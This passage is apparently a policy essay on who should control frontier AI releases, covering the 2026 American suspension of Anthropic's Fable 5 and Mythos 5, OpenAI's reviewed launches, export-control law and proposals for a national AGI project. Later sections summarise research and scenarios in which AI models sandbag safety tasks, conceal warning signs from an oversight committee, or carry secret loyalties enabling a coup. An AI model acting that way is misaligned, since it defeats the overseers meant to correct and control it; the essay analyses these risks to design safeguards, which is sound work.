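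This limit is easier to write than one for drones because a launch is a single, recognisable act, and machine speed offers too little advantage to justify giving up human control. A limit on how much AI may shape what the president hears beforehand is harder to write. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged that the system was wrong and reported a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov doubted it partly because it was new and because an American attack with only five missiles made little sense to him.

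An officer today might have less reason to doubt an AI model that had been right for years and produced a fluent explanation of its warning. A president with perhaps ten minutes to decide could keep full legal control but depend almost entirely on that explanation. The Senate committee's ban would not prevent this, nor does it cover the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning in a separate bill in June.

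## Granting, limiting and suspending a release: the American cases of 2026

A defence official who approves a system can also specify which units may use it and where. Similarly, a civilian launch authority can release a model to everyone, delay it, release it only to named users, attach conditions such as a filter for hacking requests, or suspend a model that people are already using.

Every option short of a full release depends on something the launch authority may not control. A delay helps only if somebody uses the time, for instance to repair hospital software. A list of named users works if the developer can tell who is using the model, and a filter works until someone gets around it. Suspension works while the developer runs the model on its own computers, but it cuts off careful users along with careless ones.

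Over four weeks in June and July 2026, American officials forced two models offline, later allowed one of them to be offered again to a list of approved organisations, and limited a third to about twenty customers before its public launch.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by date

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

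Before Fable 5 launched, American officials joined Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff in trying to defeat its safeguards, for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, which is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

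By Friday 12 June the government had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got around some of Fable's safeguards. Accounts of the next few hours differ. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks said the company refused to repair the flaw or withdraw the model. According to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, Anthropic says it got a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details. Both sides could be telling most of the truth. Officials may have made a sincere request but left Anthropic too little time to reproduce the jailbreak, which it would have wanted to do before withdrawing its newest product.

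At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which immediately required it to have a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, citing Bloomberg, describes the threat of prosecution behind the order. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night.

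Lutnick wrote again on Friday 26 June, this time allowing Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On Tuesday 30 June he lifted the controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The public had been without it for nineteen days, after an initial three days of access.

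### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick's order left American citizens and permanent residents free to use both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably check nationality in real time. An online service may know a user's email address, payment card and rough location, but these don't show whether someone in Ohio is a citizen or a student on a visa.

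The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that such a control could keep some of the researchers who would have to repair a model from accessing it.

Anthropic might have kept a few American users online. A water company, for example, could have certified that only citizens would use the model, but this was hardly practical on a Friday evening, with prosecution possible if the certificate was wrong. It looks more feasible over two weeks, and Lutnick's list of approved organisations was a version of it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but offers no evidence of that. The practical difficulty is enough to explain the shutdown over the first weekend.

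The suspension hurt defenders but did not affect attackers who already had another capable model. Glasswing's partners lost Mythos 5, which they had for defensive work, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that allied countries lost cyber capabilities as well.

### The disputed evidence

Lutnick's first letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic says officials had described their evidence to it only verbally. Sacks said publicly that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

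Anthropic later reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and concluded that the finding was minor. In the report, Fable 5 identified a number of software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

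The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence about harder targets, because researchers demonstrating a bypass may well stop once it works. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it was judging its own product. The government could have published its own tests, but CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, stopped publishing assessments that same month.

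According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards that their own department had treated as inadequate. Jeffrey Kessler runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the order to an evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI when members pressed him on who did the analysis.

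Officials also had concerns largely unrelated to Fable's filters. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national-security systems. Semafor reported concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

These worries explain the order better than the jailbreak does. A way around Fable's safeguards is an odd reason to suspend Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and which only chosen partners could use. Doubts about those partners would be a better reason. And a government that needed time to repair its own systems would want to stop any model this good at hacking, however strong its filters. A better filter would address only the jailbreak. The letter gave no specifics, so Anthropic had to guess whether Lutnick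 wanted stronger safeguards, a different list of partners or a few more weeks.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. By Anthropic's own measurement, it stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the rare answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

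Fable 5's filters were already designed to refuse many harmless requests, to leave a margin for error. The new classifier inconveniences ordinary programmers by wrongly flagging more of these requests during routine coding. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead.

The company also made four commitments to the government:

1. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the testers.
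2. It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
3. It will provide teams and computing power for joint research.
4. It will help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued earlier work. Lutnick's letter of 26 June contains a vaguer promise that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Neither side has explained "releases", which could mean notifying the government as a courtesy before the next launch or giving it something close to a right of approval.

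Lutnick had barred foreigners from using Fable 5, and on 1 July they regained access with a stricter filter. None of the changes Anthropic published concerns nationality, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) points out that it was unclear how the company had dealt with the department's concern about foreign users. Most likely, officials targeted foreigners because the available law regulated nationality, and mainly wanted a say over the model's safeguards and partners.

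Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have also started drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little work it takes to use and how easily other people could find it. A launch authority could tie its decisions to such a scale, keeping the model online while a narrow jailbreak is repaired but suspending it over a universal one that anyone could copy. In June, Anthropic would presumably have scored Amazon's finding low and Sacks would have scored it high, so the scale would settle such a dispute only if somebody independent did the scoring.

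### GPT-5.6: a request before the launch

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told the outlet that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials were also still building the testing framework required by Executive Order 14409, issued three weeks earlier.

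Lutnick, whose department had sent the letters to Anthropic, spoke to Sam Altman on Wednesday 24 June. He wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware repeats a stronger version from unnamed sources, who said Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model publicly without prior approval. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that companies were unsure who was in charge, because Anthropic's order had come from the Commerce Department and OpenAI's request from the White House.

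The limited preview began on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI planned to give access to 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report that Quartz (2026) cites. Altman's memo to staff, which The Information quotes, described the government approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". These are different arrangements, since a company can share a list without asking anyone to approve it. The memo is probably the franker account, because Altman had less reason to be diplomatic with his own staff.

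CAISI tested the model over the following days, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. The company announced a public launch on 7 July and released the model on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it, arguing that such a system keeps the best tools from the people who defend networks and should not become the "long-term default". According to CNA, Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

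### GPT-6 Astra: a review with an unclear effect

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, went through the administration's voluntary review first. On 2 September Altman called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Lutnick was interviewing him on stage at a conference in North Carolina, so he had reason to be polite. His remark establishes that a review took place, but not that it changed the release date, the safeguards or the first customers. He could have called it productive because testers found a serious flaw, or because they found nothing and finished early.

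OpenAI had its own reasons for caution. The day before the interview, it published *Path to Astra* (2026), which classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines such a model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Its policy requires stronger safeguards for a model at that level, during development and before release. Its safety overview for Astra also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from use even inside the company.

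### Whether the government approves releases

On 30 June Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". About a week later, the White House denied approving anything. Reporters had described the go-ahead for GPT-5.6 as a "green light", and an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios, *Scoop*, July 2026).

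The official was right about the law for GPT-5.6. Nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait, the June order rules out reading its review scheme as a licence requirement, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI itself described its restraint as voluntary. Lutnick's word was also accurate, because Anthropic legally needed his permission to serve foreigners and so could not relaunch Fable 5 worldwide until he agreed. But the general claim that release decisions rest entirely with the companies cannot be right, since Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 in June lasted only three days.

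Kessler was more candid about how the two arrangements fit together. According to S&P Global, when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that the export-control bureau he heads has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that skip the voluntary route, and that the industry now knows this. A developer can still refuse a review, but it has to expect a letter from the bureau if it does.

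### Choosing the first customers

Executive Order 14409 lets a developer choose its trusted partners together with the government, but in practice officials soon had more influence over the choice. The institutions that regained access to Mythos 5 were those listed in an annex to Lutnick's letter, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

The government stayed involved in decisions about access after the order ended. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls on both models were gone, but said it was still coordinating with the government before extending Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. If the controls had ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give any of them access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), citing a CNBC report with two unnamed sources, says that by 18 July the government was deciding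 which organisations got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme similar to Glasswing. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

Officials know things about customers that a developer can't. An intelligence agency may have learned, for example, that a foreign service is already inside a hospital supplier's network, so that giving the supplier Mythos 5 would also give it to the intruders. That supports a power to object to particular customers, but not a power to draw up the whole list, for which officials would also have to judge which of two banks deserves earlier access. Nobody has published criteria for the choice, so an organisation missing from the list can't tell whether officials distrust it, overlooked it or preferred a competitor.

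Altman's distinction between testing and picking customers therefore seems largely right. A workable rule might let the developer propose partners and let officials reject one for a security reason, which they would have to record even if they kept it secret.

### The cases compared

The day counts in the table begin at the start of each restriction. For GPT-5.6, that is the day the preview began, assuming that OpenAI would otherwise have launched publicly that day.

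| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Export-control order | Same order | Request before launch | Voluntary review |
| Agency | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Two White House offices; CAISI tested | Federal reviewers under the August framework |
| Stated reason | Jailbreak that Amazon reported | Same, plus reported concern about partners' links to China | "Mythos-like" capability | Early look at an advanced model |
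| Delay | 19 days offline | 14 days for approved organisations, longer for others | Up to 13 days | Unclear |
| Conditions | No public list; Anthropic added a classifier | Approved organisations first; the list could change | About 20 partners at first | Unclear |
| Published evidence | Anthropic's account of its tests | Same | OpenAI's tests | OpenAI's tests |

All the evidence in the bottom row comes from the developers. Outsiders can compare what Anthropic and OpenAI claim but cannot check whether the government held the two companies to the same standard.

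Anthropic took some of the precautions in these cases without any prompting from the state. In April it had released an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to selected institutions. For the June launch it reserved Mythos 5 for partners, doubled its safeguards staff in the month beforehand, and required Fable's customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study misuse. It admits that this last rule did some harm to its relations with customers. Lutnick's order imposed the shutdown, which Anthropic plainly had not wanted, and led to the new classifier.

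The government's effect on OpenAI's release is harder to determine. OpenAI attributed the limited preview to the government's request, but it also gave a technical reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases. In tests on two web browsers, the model had found flaws but had not produced a complete working attack on its own, which left it below the company's Critical level. OpenAI conceded that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. It might therefore have started with a small group anyway, in which case the government caused only part of the thirteen days and perhaps changed the list of partners.

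The companies have also held models back for longer than the government did. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September without being ordered to.

### Export control as a way to stop a model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send in confidence to a single company, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, describes the June letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

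The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that they didn't need to sign off on this letter. One department could therefore cut off access to a product worldwide in an evening.

It is much less clear whether the law allowed it. American export rules apply to sending technology abroad and to "releasing" it to a foreigner inside the United States, which the rules call a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt counts as a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. BIS has classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not a release.

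The department's best reply is that access to a model's answers may eventually give away much of its technology through distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the compiled form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. It is hard to see why a laborious way of copying should matter for models if it doesn't for ordinary software. The House of Representatives apparently also doubted that the existing rules covered remote access, since in January it passed a bill to extend export controls to it.

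The letter also had narrower problems. Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality, so a Canadian nurse, for example, needed a licence to use Fable 5. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask for the factual basis for this (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other developers' models had the same capability, what would persuade him to lift the order, and who would decide. They requested answers by 26 June.

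Rozenshtein was more generous about the legal authority, which he called plausible. He argued that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained what someone needed to develop a cyberweapon. But he published this a day before Bloomberg printed the letter, in which Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without mentioning particular answers. The theory therefore fits this order poorly.

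Rozenshtein's main criticism still holds because it concerns how officials reached the decision. He describes a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts", sent while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. None of this shows that Lutnick acted out of spite, but without a published standard he had no good way to rule it out.

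Even a lawful export control would be poorly suited to the danger, because it distinguishes users by nationality, and a criminal in Texas can attack a hospital as easily as one abroad. It also has little effect on open-weight models that are already public. No letter to Anthropic could restrict Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic says reproduced the results in Amazon's report.

### The case for an emergency power

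Some power to stop a model quickly is still worth having. If someone had posted a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 on 12 June that gave any user the full hacking ability of Mythos, attackers could have used it all weekend, and a reviewing body with a 30-day window would have been no help. A developer might also hesitate for a few hours, allowing more harm, before cutting off hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's estimate.

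Few of the people involved in the dispute reject such a power outright. Brad Carson, who heads a political committee that supports AI safety, told CNN that the government can properly recall dangerous AI models, as it does other products, if it acts transparently and fairly. But he called the Fable order "possibly lawless". Anthropic also objected to the order, but repeated in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process.

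It is difficult to decide what should justify suspending a model. Probably no current model can resist every jailbreak, so if the existence of a jailbreak is enough, officials can suspend any model at any time. Anthropic argued that this standard would halt nearly all new releases. A better standard would require evidence that the model gives people a dangerous ability they can't already get elsewhere. Officials would then have to test competing models before the suspension or soon after it.

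A statute could keep most of the speed of Lutnick's letter by letting a named official suspend a model immediately. The official would have to give the developer the evidence the same day and specify what repair would end the suspension. The order would expire after, say, 14 days unless the official renewed it in writing. Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately, and the airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate board to review whether there is an emergency. The board must decide within five days.

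Under such a rule, Lutnick could still have acted on 12 June, but he would have had to give Anthropic his reasons that evening. By 26 June he would have had to decide both whether a stricter filter was enough for Fable 5 and whether 100 institutions could have Mythos 5.

Clear terms would also affect whether companies report flaws. The June suspension began because Amazon's researchers found a weakness and the government heard about it. If a company expects that reporting a modest jailbreak could take its main product offline for weeks, with no stated terms for restoring it, its lawyers will look for a threshold below which its engineers need not report one.

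## When the state builds and launches the system itself

Suppose Congress merges Ardley with its rivals into a national laboratory, which finishes a successor to Larch at a guarded site in Nevada. Nobody applies for permission to launch the model, because the government that would give permission owns it. Its first users are the laboratory's researchers, and everyone who knows they have started using it holds a security clearance from that same government.

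In a state-run project, the government both develops the system and approves its launch, so the public no longer hears the developer and the approving authority argue. When the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, Anthropic published its objections and its own tests of competing models. A national laboratory would have little reason to publish anything similar, and an engineer who did so on her own might go to prison for disclosing secrets.

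A state that runs a hazardous plant itself can keep what happens there secret for decades. In December 1949, staff at Hanford, the US government's plutonium works in Washington State, deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine into the air, probably to test ways of detecting Soviet plants. People who lived downwind did not learn of it until 1986. Two years later, Congress created an outside safety board for the weapons plants. The board publishes recommendations, which the Energy Secretary must answer, but it cannot close a plant.

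### The case for a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to MeriTalk, this was the top of its 32 recommendations. The Commission wanted Congress to fund leading companies through long-term contracts, and it wanted the Pentagon to give the project's orders priority over other customers' orders. It did not specify who would decide whether to use the resulting system.

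Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case that June in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that some form of government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, possibly as a joint venture more like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing than outright nationalisation.

Aschenbrenner doubts that any company could keep its model weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service. A rival that stole the weights would decide how carefully to use them, whatever caution the original developer had shown. The state could vet researchers, monitor them constantly, make them work in rooms built for secret material and guard the data centres. But the Manhattan Project also had guards and vetting, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949,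 closely copied that design.

He also wants one accountable command. An elected government already controls the armed forces, and he thinks it should control superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) for the same reason. A chief executive with sole command of such a system might be able to overthrow the government, and company boards have a poor record of restraining chief executives. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within five days. In a state, courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders can restrain the leader.

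A merged project could also slow down with less risk of being overtaken. Suppose three American companies are each a month apart and the best Chinese developer is six months behind the leader. If the leader pauses for three months to investigate a warning sign, it falls to third place among the American companies. A single American project could pause for the same three months and still be three months ahead of the Chinese developer.

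A law that made every company wait would achieve this without a merger. Aschenbrenner replies that regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week and officials had to act on ambiguous data. He may be right, but he admits he is not confident that a government project would cope either.

### What policy followed

Early in 2025, Axios (2025) found a broad bipartisan desire in Washington to outcompete China and little interest in regulating AI. The closest thing to a national project was the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched that November, comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. His order directed the Energy Department to combine federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI models for research, but left frontier development to the companies.

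In 2026 the government moved towards reviewing private models and buying them from several suppliers. By early December it had announced no state-run programme to build AGI. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project has not failed yet, since it covers the period to the end of 2028. The Pentagon's threat in February to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic also suggests officials would consider taking control of a company's model if they wanted it badly enough.

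Others have planned for that possibility. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covers espionage, ownership and the chain of command. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven features to reduce the risks if the US government took direct control.

### Why one project might be worse

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found it very unclear whether centralising Western AGI development in one project would be good or bad. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note, they tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case, in which AI progress accelerates so much that the first successful project becomes a de facto world government without anyone planning it.

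Hadshar and Davidson point out that a faster American project might widen its lead in the race with China enough to relax, or might prompt China to speed up. The atomic precedent is discouraging, because two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned a modest Soviet bomb project into a crash programme under Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief.

A national project can also continue after its original justification is gone. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost everyone else kept working on the bomb.

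Outsiders would also find a single project harder to judge. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models, and anyone with access to those models could check Anthropic's claims. If one laboratory had the only advanced model, critics would have nothing to compare that model with.

### How loyal AI could replace the cooperation of many

Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders and the public to keep working, so the attempt can fail if enough people refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation. Their argument concerns systems that surpass top experts at planning, weapons design and hacking, and that can eventually replace soldiers, so it does not apply to a model like Larch.

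Suppose an illegal order needs 100 officers to carry it out, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all obey is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If 100 copies of one AI model do the same work, they will probably all react alike, so the chance that all obey is closer to 95%. Real officers influence one another, so 0.6% is too low, but at least one refusal is still more likely among 100 people than among 100 copies.

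A state could end up with obedient systems without anyone planning a coup. In one of the paper's examples, an army in a hurry buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order.

A leader could also make the loyalty secret. Once AI does most AI research, the head of a project could have the current models build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones until an army unknowingly deployed a system that had it. This would be more dangerous than a backdoor that triggers one fixed behaviour, because the system would pursue his interests in situations he had not foreseen. Davidson and his co-authors think it would be very difficult to do this unnoticed now, because it would take a lot of technical work. An automated laboratory could do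 that work without involving other people.

Even without loyal robots, a few people might have sole use of the best models for hacking and political strategy. Researchers need access to frontier models today, but they might lose it once AI replaces them. A leader, meanwhile, could demand unmonitored access on grounds of national security.

The paper combines these routes in a fictional state project called Prometheus. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier development under Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his work, so he orders a secret loyalty built into every later model. No outside organisation is advanced enough to find it, and eventually his combat robots surround the White House. The elected president is supposed to head the chain of command, but he has no way to check whom the machines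 obey.

Aschenbrenner trusts the state partly because its generals refuse illegal orders, but that protection shrinks as an army replaces people with machines, which weakens an important part of his case.

How far a single project could pull ahead is uncertain. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone would produce as much AI progress as three recent years did. If that happened, a rival four months behind might have no tools able to audit the leader's models. The estimate is untested because no laboratory has fully automated its research.

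Davidson and colleagues don't claim to know how many leaders would try to seize power, and they accept that a central project might improve security and reduce racing. They would still avoid such a project unless it proved necessary for reducing other risks. Their argument also applies to companies, since they think company executives are the people most likely to plant secret loyalties in AI systems, so it supports having several projects more than it supports private ownership.

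### The committee in *AI 2027*

A government could run a project jointly with a company without taking full ownership. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in 2025, imagines who would make the decisions in such a project. A fictional company, OpenBrain, has an AI called Agent-4 that does most of its research and runs its cybersecurity. A whistleblower leaks a memo suggesting that Agent-4 may be working against the company. The White House, which also worries that OpenBrain has become too powerful, expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee.

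The scenario has two endings. In one of them the committee later gains more members and more power.

| | At first, October 2027 | Later, in the slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Company leaders and several government employees, with ten votes | Five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President |
| What they see | Briefings from worried and less worried researchers | Logs of everyone's use of the models, except consumers' |
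| What they decide | Whether to keep using Agent-4 inside the company | Changes to the rules that the models should follow |

The worried researchers have evidence. When they disrupt copies of Agent-4 with random noise, its work on some safety tasks improves, as if it had been trying to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover when its task gives it no reason to. Less worried colleagues reply that this is inconclusive and that the Chinese project is two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests more safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

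In one ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Several of its members run the company that would have to stop using it, and a compromise lets them approve continued use while feeling cautious. The researchers are also expected to prove that Agent-4 is dangerous, which they can't do, while the executives don't have to prove that it is safe. Thiokol's engineers had the same burden of proof before the Challenger launch.

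The first vote makes later ones easier. A few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear without solving the problem. Agent-4's successor then learns what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. The members see that nothing bad has happened since their vote, so they give the new system more freedom.

In the other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its own fear. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate copies of Agent-4 and question them separately until the copies contradict one another. This gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Two changed votes would reverse the committee's decision, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose the vote counts, so they are not evidence of how a real committee would behave.

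Even in the better ending, the President merges the leading companies into OpenBrain, and the enlarged committee controls the country's most capable AI during an election. The committee gives both major parties equal access, partly from idealism and partly because its members fear that somebody would expose them. Few of its members support the opposition candidate, who argues that Congress should control the AI instead.

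Earlier in the scenario, OpenBrain promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company. British testers therefore never saw the model that was already doing the company's research. An agreement about a state project would need to count internal use as deployment from the first day.

The scenario depends on one company being well ahead. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind, because several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A committee that controlled only one of the three companies could not have stopped the others.

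### Testing the safeguards

Requiring several people to approve a launch helps only if they can disagree. Suppose each of three approvers would wrongly accept a dangerous launch one time in five. If they judge independently, all three would accept it less than one time in 100. If one president appointed them all and they read the same briefing, all three could accept it close to one time in five.

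Approvers from different branches of government would be more independent, but the American Constitution limits what Congress can arrange. The Senate can confirm the project's leaders. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn individual executive decisions without passing a law, and in 1986 that it cannot keep for itself the power to dismiss officials who carry out the laws. A statute giving members of Congress a vote on each launch would probably fail in court. Congress could instead ban a particular kind of launch until it passed another law allowing it.

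Auditors need extensive access to an AI model to find hidden loyalties. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The teams that could examine its training data succeeded, and a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors of a state project would therefore need its data, code and records of changes, and clearances that the project's leaders could not revoke. They would also need AI tools from outside the project, because a compromised model might help to hide a loyalty in its successor.

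Some simpler measures would make the auditors' job easier. If separate teams write the model's rules, prepare the data and run the training, a conspirator has to recruit people in several places. The project can also take a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and give copies of the fingerprint to other agencies, so that anyone can detect later tampering. But the fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that the model already had by then.

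Published rules of use let people argue in advance about questions such as whom a model should obey if a president and a court disagree. Davidson and colleagues propose that the rules forbid using government AI for partisan gain and forbid helping anyone insert a secret loyalty into a model. Readers can't tell from the rules whether the model follows them, so the project should also publish test results, or at least show them to legislators from every major party. In a classified project, officials could also keep a secret annex with exceptions to the published rules.

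According to the paper, suppliers' contracts may offer some protection because a government cannot change their terms by itself. This looks optimistic after the events of 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use and the Pentagon largely replaced the company within months. A state-run project might have no outside supplier that could refuse.

Legislators can be briefed on a secret system and still be unable to evaluate it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting his staff, which the secrecy rules prevented. He put a copy of the letter in a safe, and the public learned of the programme more than two years later.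 Legislators overseeing an AI project would need technical staff with security clearances who could test the model themselves and read its logs.

Software can help with the logs. OpenAI is developing tools for officials who oversee the government's use of AI, and the participating institutions would control the evidence and findings. Only authorised officials would see the findings, so the public would still depend on those officials to disclose problems. If OpenAI were also a supplier to the project under review, the overseers would want a second set of tools from another company.

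Shared technical control is harder to ignore than a rule on paper. Since 1979 cryptographers have known how to split a key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it but any two learn nothing about it. A project could encrypt its model's weights and give the parts of the key to different institutions. If each of five holders were independently unavailable 10% of the time, at least three would be available more than 99% of the time. Requiring all five would reduce that to 59%, which would tempt people to keep a spare key.

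The key protects the weights only until the holders unlock them. After that, whoever runs the computers could copy the model or keep it running, so the hardware should require new approval every few days. Stopping the model should take fewer people than starting it. Perhaps one holder could stop it for 48 hours, and three would have to agree to extend the stop. A president who could dismiss or threaten three holders would still control the key.

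A determined leader could eventually remove many of these protections. But Davidson and colleagues argue that some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts. Removing the safeguards also takes time, and other officials may notice.

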